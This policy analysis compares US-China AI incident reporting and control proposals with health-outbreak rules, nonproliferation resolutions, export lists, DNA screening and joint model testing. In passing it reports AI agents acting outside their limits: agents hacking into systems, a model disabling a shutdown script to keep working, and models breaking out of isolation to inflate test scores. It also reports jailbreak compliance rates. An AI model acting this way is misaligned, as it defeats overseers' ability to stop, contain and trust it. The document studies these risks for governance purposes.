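The rule gives a sensible result here, but it would also require reports of trivial incidents. Tencent's agents behaved unexpectedly and targeted a web page in Canada when they tried to find out which entrance most visitors to a zoo use. That could count as two yes answers, so China might have had to send a formal warning. Negotiators could avoid this by requiring a yes to the question about serious damage and to one other question.

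To answer the question about unusual behavior, officials need to know what is normal. Health officials know roughly how many cases of measles to expect in a year, but there is no such baseline for AI agents. If break-ins by agents became common, officials could also argue that the break-ins were no longer unexpected and stop reporting them.

Lists of incidents that governments must always report have a similar problem. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from GCSP, a security policy center in Geneva, proposes a definition that includes the theft of a model's parameters, harmful autonomous cyberattacks and "behaviors outside intended limits". Theft could be on such a list, as smallpox is under the Regulations, because investigators can often establish that it happened. But "behaviors outside intended limits" could cover almost any malfunction.

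GCSP also proposes a reporting window of about 72 hours, similar to the two health deadlines combined. That is too slow for AI agents, which can copy files in minutes, whereas a virus usually takes days to make the next person ill.

The health regulations also differ from most AI proposals in who has to report. The main duty falls on the country where the event occurs, which in the port case might be China. But a country that finds evidence of a risk abroad, such as an infected traveler, should also tell WHO within 24 hours. An AI protocol could include both duties.

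### When a government stays silent

Article 9 lets WHO use information from other sources, such as news reports, doctors or other governments, without waiting for the country concerned to report. WHO must then ask that country to confirm the event. Article 10 gives the country 24 hours to send a first reply and whatever public health information it has.

If the country turns down WHO's offer to help assess the risk and the danger is great enough, WHO can share what it knows with other governments. Without these provisions, nobody would have the right to ask a government why it had ignored its duty to report.

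WHO gets a lot of its information this way. In an average month its staff detected about 1,000 relevant signals and identified 35 new events, according to slides published by PAHO (2023), WHO's regional office for the Americas.

The regulations call a country's reply "verification", but this is weaker than verification in arms control because the government itself confirms what is happening. WHO can offer to help organize an investigation on the ground, but it cannot send a team without the government's consent.

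The regulations also give governments some confidentiality. WHO normally does not share their reports with other countries until it has declared an emergency, confirmed that the disease is spreading internationally, or found that the reporting country cannot contain it. A US-China channel could not offer this confidentiality, because each government would be reporting directly to its rival.

### How consistently officials apply the rule

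In late 2009, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues asked the focal points of 193 countries to judge whether ten invented events should be reported to the World Health Organization, and 142 replied (*Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, 2011). The events included drinking water contaminated with arsenic and a pneumonia that killed health workers. Seven experts judged the same events, and the researchers used their answer as the standard if at least five agreed.

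| Events | Share of officials who agreed with the experts |
|---|---|
| Five that the experts would report | 76 to 91 percent, with a median of 82 |
| Four that the experts would not report | 42 to 60 percent, with a median of 51 |
| One outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease | No standard, because the experts disagreed |

The officials recognized most of the serious events but also wanted to report many minor ones. They disagreed most often about the risk of international spread. Sixty-four percent broke the two-answer rule at least once, for example by answering yes twice and then deciding that the event did not have to be reported. If they had followed the rule more strictly, they would have reported even more of the minor events.

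The study measured what officials thought they should report, which may differ from what their governments would let them report. Officials may also have wanted to look conscientious. WHO paid for the study and employed two of its five authors, though the results do not reflect especially well on the annex.

The rule also proved broad when tested on real events. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* applied it to 175 events, such as the appearance of a new pathogen or of drug resistance. The two-answer rule required notice of 124 of them, but experts considered only 46 to be of international concern.

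Haustein and colleagues do not think unnecessary reports are a major problem as long as there are few reports overall. Washington and Beijing would be more concerned about them, since each report gives a rival information. They would also often disagree about what to report. For the four events that divided officials most, a median of 55 percent chose the most common answer, so two officials picked at random would give different answers about half the time. Before their channel opens, the two governments could give their duty officers the same ten invented AI incidents and compare the answers.

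### The first weeks of Covid-19

In December 2019, doctors in Wuhan noticed several patients with an unexplained pneumonia. On 30 December the city's health commission sent urgent notices to hospitals, and the news soon leaked. WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December from public sources, including the commission's website. On 1 January it asked China for more information under the regulations. Chinese officials replied on 3 January, after the 24-hour limit had passed, and described 44 cases.

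By 30 December, officials had clear grounds under Annex 2 to report the outbreak. The pneumonia was severe and its cause was unknown, so they could answer yes to the first two questions without knowing whether it spread between people. Chinese authorities confirmed person-to-person spread only on 20 January. In the meantime, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues.

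The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response examined these weeks at the request of WHO's members. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, led the panel. Its May 2021 report praised the doctors who had spotted the outbreak but found the international alert system far too slow. The panel thought WHO could have declared an emergency by 22 January, eight days before it did. It also concluded that the regulations hindered rapid action more than they helped it, and criticized the many countries that waited through February to see what would happen.

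The provisions on unofficial reports worked in one respect, because WHO asked China questions within about a day of the leak. But WHO could not make China answer fully. The panel wanted WHO to have the power to publish information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice. The 2024 amendments gave WHO neither power.

### Why governments delay

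A country that reports an outbreak may suffer for it immediately, while most of the benefit goes to others. In November 2021 South Africa promptly reported a new variant of the coronavirus, later named Omicron. Within days, Britain, the United States and many other countries restricted travel from southern Africa. WHO advises against unnecessary restrictions, but its recommendations are not binding, so WHO cannot protect a country that reports early.

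Annex 2 makes this conflict worse because it counts the risk of trade or travel restrictions as a reason to report. A government may therefore have the strongest duty to report an outbreak when those restrictions would harm it most.

In *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, only 5 percent of officials said they had ever decided not to notify WHO of a potential emergency. One gave the reason as "maybe fear of its impact". The true share may be higher, because the officials were describing their own compliance and may not make the final decision. For instance, the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* requires the focal point to get the health ministry's approval before it reports a confirmed case of one of the four listed diseases.

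Some reporting delays are unintentional. Haustein and colleagues suggest that poor disease surveillance and slow information flow within countries may explain why focal points were not yet giving WHO much early warning. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a government is hiding an outbreak or has not heard about it. The same doubt would arise over an AI incident, as it did over OpenAI's late notices in 2026.

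### The regulations after the pandemic

The latest amendments, which WHO's members adopted on 1 June 2024, create a new category, the "pandemic emergency", for the worst outbreaks. They also add a phrase to Annex 2 directing officials to apply the four questions to clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or new cause. That description fits the Wuhan outbreak almost exactly, although the older wording already covered it.

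The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said they could interfere with America's right to make its own health policy. They also said the amendments did too little about political influence on WHO during epidemics, especially from China, according to Observador's *Estados Unidos rejeitam alterações adotadas pela OMS para combater pandemias* (2025). WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied that the amendments respect sovereignty and that WHO cannot order lockdowns.

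By September 2025, when the amendments took effect for most countries, 11 of the 196 parties had rejected them. A campaigner's blog post, *Who Else Rejected the 2024 IHR Amendments?* (Nass, 2026), attributes this count to WHO and adds that New Zealand sent its rejection in March 2026. Countries that reject the amendments remain under the older text, which has the same two-answer rule.

Trump also ordered the United States out of WHO in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. Countries outside WHO can still take part in the regulations, so leaving does not have to end American reporting. But Pacific Forum's *The Pilot* warns that without American leadership and money, WHO may be poorly prepared to monitor new or modified pathogens.

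WHO's members adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, without the United States. Countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits of studying them, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). They missed their target of May 2026 and now hope to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

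The dispute is about what countries get in return for sharing samples and genetic data. Poorer countries want a guarantee that they will receive vaccines and treatments developed from what they share. Richer countries want users to have anonymous access to the data, which would make it hard to hold a drug company to any such promise, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that in September delegates were also still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential".

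The United States has opposed even non-binding texts on pandemics. In October 2026 it joined Israel and Argentina in voting against a UN pandemic declaration that 153 countries supported, according to Arete News' *U.N. adopts pandemic declaration as global health divisions deepen* (2026).

### Should governments treat AI like a pathogen?

Shortly after the September summit, Yang (2026) argued in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that Trump and Xi had followed the wrong precedent. A hotline suits nuclear weapons because a few states own them, keep them in known places and control them through a chain of command. Most AI risk does not fit this description. Yang points to OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, and where Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority by September. He wants an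 early-warning system for AI, and complains that the new channel seems to be little more than an open line between Bessent and He Lifeng.

The comparison with disease outbreaks works well for altered open-weight models. Like a virus, such a model can spread through many countries without anyone knowing who has it, and the first government to notice a problem may have nothing to do with the model's origin. Everyone would benefit if that government quickly described the danger without having to blame anyone. Yang also accepts that the hotline approach fits part of the problem, such as decisions about nuclear weapons.

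The comparison with disease outbreaks works less well for an agent that a company or an intelligence agency runs, because a virus has no operator who can switch it off or give it orders. A government that shares a virus sample may give up some commercial advantage, but one that shares a powerful AI model gives its rival the technology itself. In his response to Chan, Qi Haotian also recommends disease surveillance as an example, but says that such systems are "not directly transferable" to AI.

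The lack of an AI body with WHO's role is a more serious difficulty. WHO can routinely ask any party to the regulations about a rumored outbreak. If the United States asked China about a rumored AI accident, the question would sound like an accusation. A new body would need the trust of both governments, but the United States has just left WHO, partly because it thought China had too much influence there. It would be very unlikely to accept questions from the AI organization that China launched in July.

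Companies also learn of AI incidents before governments do. Outsiders can detect an outbreak from signs such as crowded hospitals and worried doctors, but the evidence of an AI incident may exist only in a company's logs. The health regulations address a similar problem by requiring each country to build a reporting chain from local clinics to the national government within five years, with possible extensions. The equivalent for AI would be the reporting duty for companies that Triolo wants both governments to introduce first.

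The United States and China could still copy Article 10 without creating a new organization. Either contact point could send the other a report from a journalist, a company or a researcher, and the recipient would have 24 hours to give a first reply. American officials could have used such a clause to ask China about Tencent's agents as soon as Swarmchasers published its findings, and the agents might have stopped sooner.

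## Keeping dangerous means from non-state actors: Resolution 1540, export lists and DNA screening

The health regulations apply once an outbreak has begun. Governments have other agreements to keep terrorists and criminals from getting pathogens. Rivals accept these more readily than limits on their own weapons, because they have to give up little that they want to keep. The Diplomat's *The 2024 China-US AI Dialogue Should Start With an Eye on Chem-Bio* (2024) applied the same reasoning to AI. Before the Geneva meeting, it urged China and the United States to start with systems that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons, since neither government wants terrorist groups to have such weapons.

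### What Resolution 1540 requires

In February 2004 the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed on television to passing nuclear technology to other countries. The main weapons treaties bound states and barely covered private networks like his. On 28 April the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Council to bind all UN members.

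The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* imposes three duties on states. They must give no support of any kind to non-state actors who try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them. They must pass and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing, transporting or using such weapons, or from helping or financing anyone who does. They must also control related materials by accounting for them, guarding them, policing borders and licensing exports.

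The second duty already covers part of the earlier example of the technician with a grudge. Under it, every country should have a law against making the virus as a weapon or attempting to. Each country's criminal law determines whether several weeks of chatbot conversations and an order for supplies amount to an attempt.

The third duty depends on how the resolution defines "related materials". These include equipment and technology that someone could use to develop a weapon, but only if a treaty, an international arrangement or a national control list covers them. An AI model that could teach a novice to grow anthrax is therefore probably outside the duty until a government puts it on its control list.

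### A committee without inspectors

All 15 members of the Security Council sit on the committee that oversees the resolution. Governments send it reports on their laws and controls, and its experts record each country's measures in a standard table called a matrix. The committee cannot enter a laboratory or punish anyone, and its experts visit a country only if the government invites them, usually to help it write an action plan. The committee also connects governments that need help with those that offer it.

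By October 2025, 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent at least one report and 39 had sent a voluntary action plan, according to the 1540 Committee (2025). *Non-Proliferation* (2026), by What's In Blue, an organization that follows the Council's work, adds that 157 members have named a contact point. The eight countries that have never reported may not have broken the law. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, notes that only the resolution's first three paragraphs create enforceable duties, and the request for reports is in the fourth.

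Sending a report is also much easier than controlling a pathogen. By 2022, governments had recorded 61 percent of the possible measures for nuclear weapons and 58 percent for chemical weapons, but only 50 percent for biological weapons, according to *Remarks by Daniel Feakes, Chief, BWC Implementation Support Unit* (2022). A law counts as a measure even if nobody enforces it. *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, presents it as progress that six of the eleven countries in the Southeast Asian group ASEAN have passed export control laws, though the resolution has required such controls for 22 years.

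The committee has struggled to keep up with technology. It last revised the matrix template in 2017, and in August 2025 South Korea suggested it consider whether the template was still adequate, according to UN Press. The next full review of the resolution is due by December 2027.

Rivalry among the committee's members also gets in the way. Any member can block the experts' proposals. The United States complained in November 2025 that one member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings, while Russia said that others were trying to expand the experts' role beyond their mandate. In *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, the British diplomat MacNaughtan blamed "unwarranted objections" for the missed meetings. In March 2026 only six of the nine expert posts were filled. All the members say they support the resolution, but agreeing on the danger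 has not been enough to keep the experts' work running smoothly.

### The objection that the Council was making law

Governments normally take on new legal duties by joining treaties, which they can decline to do. Resolution 1540 instead bound all countries to permanent rules adopted by the 15 members of the Security Council. The five members with vetoes also have nuclear weapons, which the resolution does not call on them to reduce. India, Pakistan, Iran, Egypt, Mexico and Switzerland were among the countries that raised concerns before the vote. The five permanent members made matters worse by discussing an American draft among themselves for months before opening the debate to the other ten, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540*.

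The main reply is that a treaty would have been too slow and would have left gaps. *WMD Terrorism and Security Council Resolution 1540* (Asada, 2007) describes the older terrorism treaties as a patchwork, with no guarantee that a new one will be ready in time for a new threat. A Council resolution binds every UN member immediately. Defenders can also point out that each government writes its own laws under the resolution, and that the resolution states that it does not alter rights under the existing weapons treaties. In 2016 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed that the resolution was consistent with the convention. Pakistan, which was on the Council in 2004, voted for the resolution despite its doubts.

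The reply seems sound for an emergency, but speed mattered less than the resolution's supporters had hoped. The resolution bound governments without their consent, but Ahlström found in an early assessment for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, that many had missed their reporting deadlines and that the resolution seemed to have had little effect on national laws. Governments have submitted many more reports since then, after two decades of workshops, training and offers of help.

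The United States and China could sponsor a similar resolution on AI, but Pakistan's warning to the Council in September about "instruments of denial of technology" suggests that many countries would raise the old objection.

### The Australia Group's shared lists

Resolution 1540 requires governments to control exports but does not specify which goods. For biology and chemistry, many governments rely on the Australia Group to decide what to control. According to *40th Anniversary of the Australia Group*, a statement by Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, fifteen countries founded the group in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran, and it has since grown to 42 countries and the European Union. Its members' commitments are political and not based on a treaty.

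The Australia Group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026) has 57 entries for viruses, 22 for bacteria, 22 for toxins and two for fungi. It applies to live cultures and to genes specific to a listed virus, even if the DNA is synthetic. It exempts vaccines and approved medicines that contain botulinum toxin. A companion list covers equipment with both peaceful and military uses, such as large fermenters and some machines that make DNA.

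Specialists from the member governments meet to discuss new technology and proposed changes to the lists, and the members adopt changes by consensus. They have to weigh an item's danger against the harm a license requirement would do to ordinary trade. For example, the group put the bacterium that causes tetanus on a separate warning list because past weapons programs had acquired it, even though it lives in soil everywhere. The members can also remove items, as they did with a virus in March 2026.

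Companies can export items on the list if their government grants a license. Suppose a German company receives an order for a large fermenter from a firm it has never heard of. The company applies for an export license, and German officials refuse because the firm's address turns out to be an empty office. Germany then informs the other members. If the same buyer tries a Dutch company, the group's guidelines call for Dutch officials to consult Germany before they approve essentially the same sale. This "no-undercut" rule is meant to stop a buyer from going from country to country until one approves the sale. The final decision stays with each government, as the Australia Group (2026) stresses in the statement from its June meeting in Paris.

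China does not belong to the Australia Group, but its own export controls cover many of the same biological agents and equipment, and the group says that many non-members use its lists. The larger gap is in what officials know about buyers. If Germany refuses to let the buyer have the fermenter and the buyer turns to a Chinese supplier, Chinese officials may see only an ordinary order. Germany could warn them privately, but no standing arrangement obliges it to.

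China's joining would not be easy for either side. At their June meeting, the members discussed their concerns about weapons activities in Russia, Iran and North Korea, and they might speak less freely with China present. China would have to accept lists that others drew up over 40 years. Export lists are also part of the trade dispute at the Biological Weapons Convention talks. In August, the chair of the talks asked Australia, Cuba and the Netherlands to look for a compromise text, according to CBW Events.

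A country can also promise to follow the group's rules without becoming a member. Albania and Montenegro did so in 2025, the first countries since Kazakhstan ten years earlier. If China took this route, it could ask in return to hear about refused sales.

### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Export lists don't cover sales within a country, and a buyer no longer needs a sample of a pathogen to obtain its genes. Biologists routinely send a DNA sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and mails it to them. Many companies first use software to compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and have staff check who the customer is and whether they have a plausible reason to want it. If something looks wrong, the company can ask questions, refuse the order and call the police.

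Most of the rules that require these checks are weak or unfinished.

| Place | Main rule | Who has to screen |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A 2024 federal framework, which President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace in May 2025 | No company directly. The framework told researchers with federal money to buy only from suppliers that screen. |
| China | The Biosecurity Law of 2021 | The law does not specifically require DNA companies to screen. Buyers of listed equipment and special biological agents must register their purchases, and individuals may not buy them. |
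| United Kingdom | Government guidance of October 2024 | Nobody. The guidance asks suppliers, makers of DNA machines and their customers to take part voluntarily. |
| European Union | The European Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025 | Suppliers of sensitive products, once the European Parliament and the member states approve the act |

Trump's order gave American officials 90 days to produce the new framework, and they missed the deadline. Two months after the order, his administration's AI Action Plan called for enforcement instead of reliance on suppliers' own assurances. It also called for a way for companies to share information about suspicious customers. That would work somewhat like the Australia Group's no-undercut rule, because a buyer refused by one company would find it harder to buy from another.

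Even under a strict American framework of this kind, a buyer who doesn't use federal money could go to a supplier that doesn't screen. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen, has put their share of the world market at about 80 percent. The figure is old and comes from the industry, but if it is roughly right, suppliers with about a fifth of the market have made no such promise. Laboratories can also buy a machine and make DNA themselves. In his reply to Chan, Michael O'Hanlon recommends screening the people who want to use the most advanced of these tools.

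Suppliers that do screen are not always careful. When Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested 38 suppliers with the FBI's knowledge, 36 shipped pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, which is on the Australia Group's list. The pieces were harmless on their own, but the result suggests that a promise to screen guarantees little unless someone tests the screening.

AI may make screening harder. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that screening software had missed many versions of dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. After updates, the software caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work, although nobody knows how many of them would be toxic. The study supports keeping the screening and updating it often.

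DNA screening could be a good subject for a joint protocol between the United States and China, which both have large DNA suppliers. Researchers from both countries and Europe have worked together on SecureDNA, a free screening system that encrypts each order before checking it, so that a company doesn't have to reveal its customers' designs. Each government could require its own suppliers to screen orders, without exchanging secrets or inspecting the other's companies. The two governments might also agree to send both countries' suppliers the same test orders and compare how many got through.

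### AI models that nobody can recall

Bessent's aim of keeping powerful AI models away from non-state actors resembles what Resolution 1540 tries to do with weapons materials. The comparison works fairly well for a closed model, which stays on the company's servers, so the company can check its customers, watch for suspicious requests, close accounts and fix a weak safeguard quickly. The company can also decline to release the model, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos Preview.

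None of this is possible with an open-weight model. Copies spread to private computers within hours, and anyone with modest skills can train the safeguards away. Nobody needs a license to get the model, so governments can't refuse one as Germany did for the fermenter. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the US export control list but exempted models that were already public, which reflects this difficulty. The Trump administration dropped the rule four months later.

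The benefit of withholding a model depends on how soon an open one catches up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall. A year earlier it had found lags of 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. Amodei gave a longer estimate of six to twelve months for Chinese models to match Mythos, but he runs a company that sells closed models and was not speaking only of open ones. An average over many tests may also be a poor guide to the lag on a single dangerous skill. Still, under all the recent estimates, governments would have at most about a year between when a dangerous ability first appears and when anyone can download it.

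### Whichever model has the weakest safeguards

If Chan is right about "safety arbitrage", each country's safety depends partly on the other's laxest company. Chan thinks common guidelines could close most of the gap, because he believes the vast majority of the best models come from these two countries.

There is evidence beyond Kimi K2.5's less reliable refusals that safeguards differ. CAISI reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. CAISI is a US government agency judging a foreign competitor's product, so an independent test would be more persuasive.

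There is less evidence that criminals choose their models this way. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its model Claude, which has comparatively strict safeguards, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. The criminal seems to have preferred a capable model to a permissive one. Arbitrage will matter more as permissive models become capable enough for such crimes.

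Shared guidelines on which requests models should refuse would not stop an extremist who can remove a model's safeguards. For open-weight models, the two governments would have to agree on what a model must be unable to do before a company publishes it.

China would be reluctant to sign such an agreement, partly because open models are among its most successful AI exports. The concern for poorer countries that Qi Haotian raised in his response to Chan also has a practical basis. A hospital in Kenya can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records abroad or depending on a foreign company that might cut it off. Independent researchers can examine the model's internals for hidden faults. Open models also help defenders, since a small software company that Anthropic would not have trusted with Mythos can use one to find security holes in its own code.

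American policy has also leaned toward allowing open-weight models. In 2024 the US Commerce Department concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting them, and recommended monitoring them closely instead. Trump's AI Action Plan encourages companies to release them. An agreement to stop publishing all such models would therefore have opponents in both capitals.

A narrower restriction might keep most of the benefits, because the hospital in Kenya doesn't need a model that can help design a virus. *Deep Ignorance* (Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that leaving dangerous biology out of a model's training data made the knowledge hard for others to train back in and hardly reduced the model's general abilities. But a user could still give the model a dangerous text and ask for help with it. The method would also be much harder to apply to hacking,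 because repairing a flaw takes the same knowledge as exploiting it.

For AI models that are already public, biology offers a more useful precedent than export licensing. Scientists published the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, and nobody can withdraw it now. Governments can still control the virus itself and the DNA that encodes it, and a careful DNA company will refuse an order for that DNA whether the customer got the sequence from a journal or a chatbot. Qi similarly argues that AI design tools are most dangerous where laboratories lack oversight and materials cross borders easily.

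A gang that extorts hospitals with an altered AI model doesn't need to order anything from a supplier that could refuse. To defend against hacking, the months before an open model catches up with the leading closed models may be best spent finding and repairing the flaws it could exploit, in both Chinese and American hospitals.

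## Joint tests of AI models and shared danger thresholds

To keep dangerous AI models away from criminals and terrorists, governments have to agree on which models are dangerous. An export list can state the size of a fermenter in liters, but a model's abilities have to be tested, and the score depends a good deal on the test method. Since 2024, ministers, scientists and companies have all tried to describe the point at which a model becomes too risky. They mostly name the same dangers, but no group of governments has yet agreed on a threshold.

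### What ministers promised in Seoul

About a week after American and Chinese officials met in Geneva, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union met in South Korea for the AI Seoul Summit. Their *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) describes two ways a model could pose severe risks. A model could be able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, obtaining or using chemical or biological weapons. It could also have the ability or "propensity" to evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human approval.

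The ministers did not say how much help is meaningful. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which the risk would be severe without safeguards, but they had only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* described this more strongly, as a commitment to develop shared thresholds.

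The United States, Britain, India, Japan and Saudi Arabia were among the countries that backed the statement. China did not back it, although six months earlier it had signed a more general declaration on AI risks at the first summit in this series, at Bletchley Park in England.

The French summit in February 2025 produced no shared thresholds. Its closing declaration was mainly about inclusive and sustainable AI. China signed it, but the United States and Britain did not.

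In practice, companies rather than governments have set the thresholds. The day before the ministers published their statement, 16 developers, including China's Zhipu AI, had promised to set their own. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, for example, defines catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. A company can choose its own wording, judge its own model and revise the threshold later, so these documents do not give two governments a common standard.

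When lawmakers set numerical thresholds, they usually choose something easier to measure than danger, such as the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. Developers can work out these figures before training begins. But the amount of computation is a poor indicator of how much information about viruses a model contains, and a small model trained on biological data could be more dangerous than a much larger chatbot.

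### The network of government testers

The Seoul ministers also wanted their countries' AI institutes to work together on testing. The institutes formed a network later in 2024, which is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States (Britain's AI Security Institute, UK AISI, 2026). It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until a meeting in San Diego, when Britain took over as coordinator. The British government said the new name reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

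China is not a member. In early 2025 it set up its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which links existing research institutions.

The network has published three joint testing exercises. In the November 2024 pilot, members ran the same tests on one of Meta's open-weight models and compared their methods. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes how they recorded details such as limits on answer length, and tried two testing platforms. Such details can affect the results, since a model that reaches the right conclusion in word 250 will fail if the tester cuts off every answer after 200 words.

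The second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The participants put more than 6,000 prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi and Kiswahili. They found that safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. The results also depended on who marked the answers, because human reviewers and an AI judge sometimes disagreed about whether a reply was harmful.

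The third exercise is the most relevant to a joint protocol because it tested AI agents. Britain, Singapore and Japan led it, and the areas tested included leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The testers took tasks from public collections and used open and closed models.

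They were mainly interested in how to test agents and did not set out to rank the models. This was sensible, because an agent's score is even easier to change than a chatbot's. For example, an agent that breaks into a practice server in 20 percent of single attempts will score about 89 percent if testers allow it ten independent attempts and count any success. Extra time, better tools or a clearer description of the task can also raise the score.

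A threshold such as "breaks into half of the practice servers" has no clear meaning until the parties agree on the number of attempts, the time limit and the tools allowed. If the United States allowed ten attempts and China allowed one, they could test the same agent, report their results honestly and still disagree about whether it was dangerous.

The countries with the most advanced models have had little part in this work. The United States belongs to the network, but UK AISI does not include it among the nine participants it names in the agent exercise. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, does not list it among the participants in the language exercise either. If American and Chinese officials exchange testing practices, as Bessent said in November they expected to, they could use the network's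 procedures. Fraud would be an easy first subject, since neither side would have to reveal anything about weapons.

### Statements that Chinese scientists helped write

Scientists have gone further than governments in saying what AI systems must not do. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior researchers from China and the West, among them Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed five red lines. No AI system should:

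- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross one of the other lines

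The signatories spoke only for themselves, and the list binds no government. Words like "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" also leave much of the disagreement unsettled. The line on cyberattacks is the most precise, and for that reason it became outdated soonest. In 2026, agents showed that they could break into a company's systems without instructions, so officials applying the rule today would mostly have to argue about the size of the loss.

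In the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* of May 2025, researchers from several countries, including the United States and China, avoided thresholds and listed research that rivals could share. They reasoned that some work on measuring risk gives nobody a competitive advantage, so rivals can exchange it as competing aircraft makers exchange safety information. This argument applies only partly to testing methods, because a developer can also use a good test of hacking skill to see what to improve.

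The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which had advisers from more than 30 countries including China, describes the evidence but does not set danger thresholds either. It says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons.

One Chinese text proposes thresholds in some detail. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, published a risk management framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for intolerable danger. These lines are structured much like the tiers in American companies' policies, so engineers in the two countries could probably understand each other's thresholds fairly quickly, though officials would still have to accept them.

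### How China's official framework describes the dangers

China's government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework is broader. The country's cybersecurity standards committee released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, ten days before Trump received Xi at the White House. The committee drafted it with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the internet regulator, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

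The TC260 committee's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) makes preventing loss of control one of its five principles and singles out agents as a prominent risk. It warns that a model pursuing a task may take system permissions and outside resources without authorization, bypass safeguards, deceive the people testing it, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. One passage cites reports of a model that disabled a shutdown script to keep working. Another describes models that broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to improve their test scores. The framework names no company, but that description closely matches the Hugging Face breach.

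The table compares its wording with the two earlier texts. The Chinese wording on biology comes from version 2.0 of the framework, as quoted by Carnegie Endowment (2025).

| Text | Loss of control | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul statement, 2024 | Evading human oversight through deception, getting round safeguards, or replication without approval | Meaningfully helping non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons |
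| Beijing red lines, 2024 | Self-copying or self-improvement without approval; undue gain of power; consistent deception of designers or regulators | Substantially helping anyone to design weapons of mass destruction |
| China's framework, 2025 and 2026 | Taking permissions or resources without authorization; bypassing safeguards; deceiving testers; refusing instructions | "Loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons |

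Negotiators could probably merge the three texts' wording on agents easily, but the wording on biology needs more care. The Seoul statement covers only non-state actors, not governments' own programs, while the scientists' red line covers everyone. The Chinese framework uses "loss of control" to mean the spread of weapons knowledge to people who should not have it. According to China Daily, the framework explains that developers often train models on broad collections of text, which may include basic knowledge about such weapons. If a protocol required notice of any "loss of control", its Chinese version might therefore cover a chatbot that taught a terrorist to grow anthrax when its English version did not.

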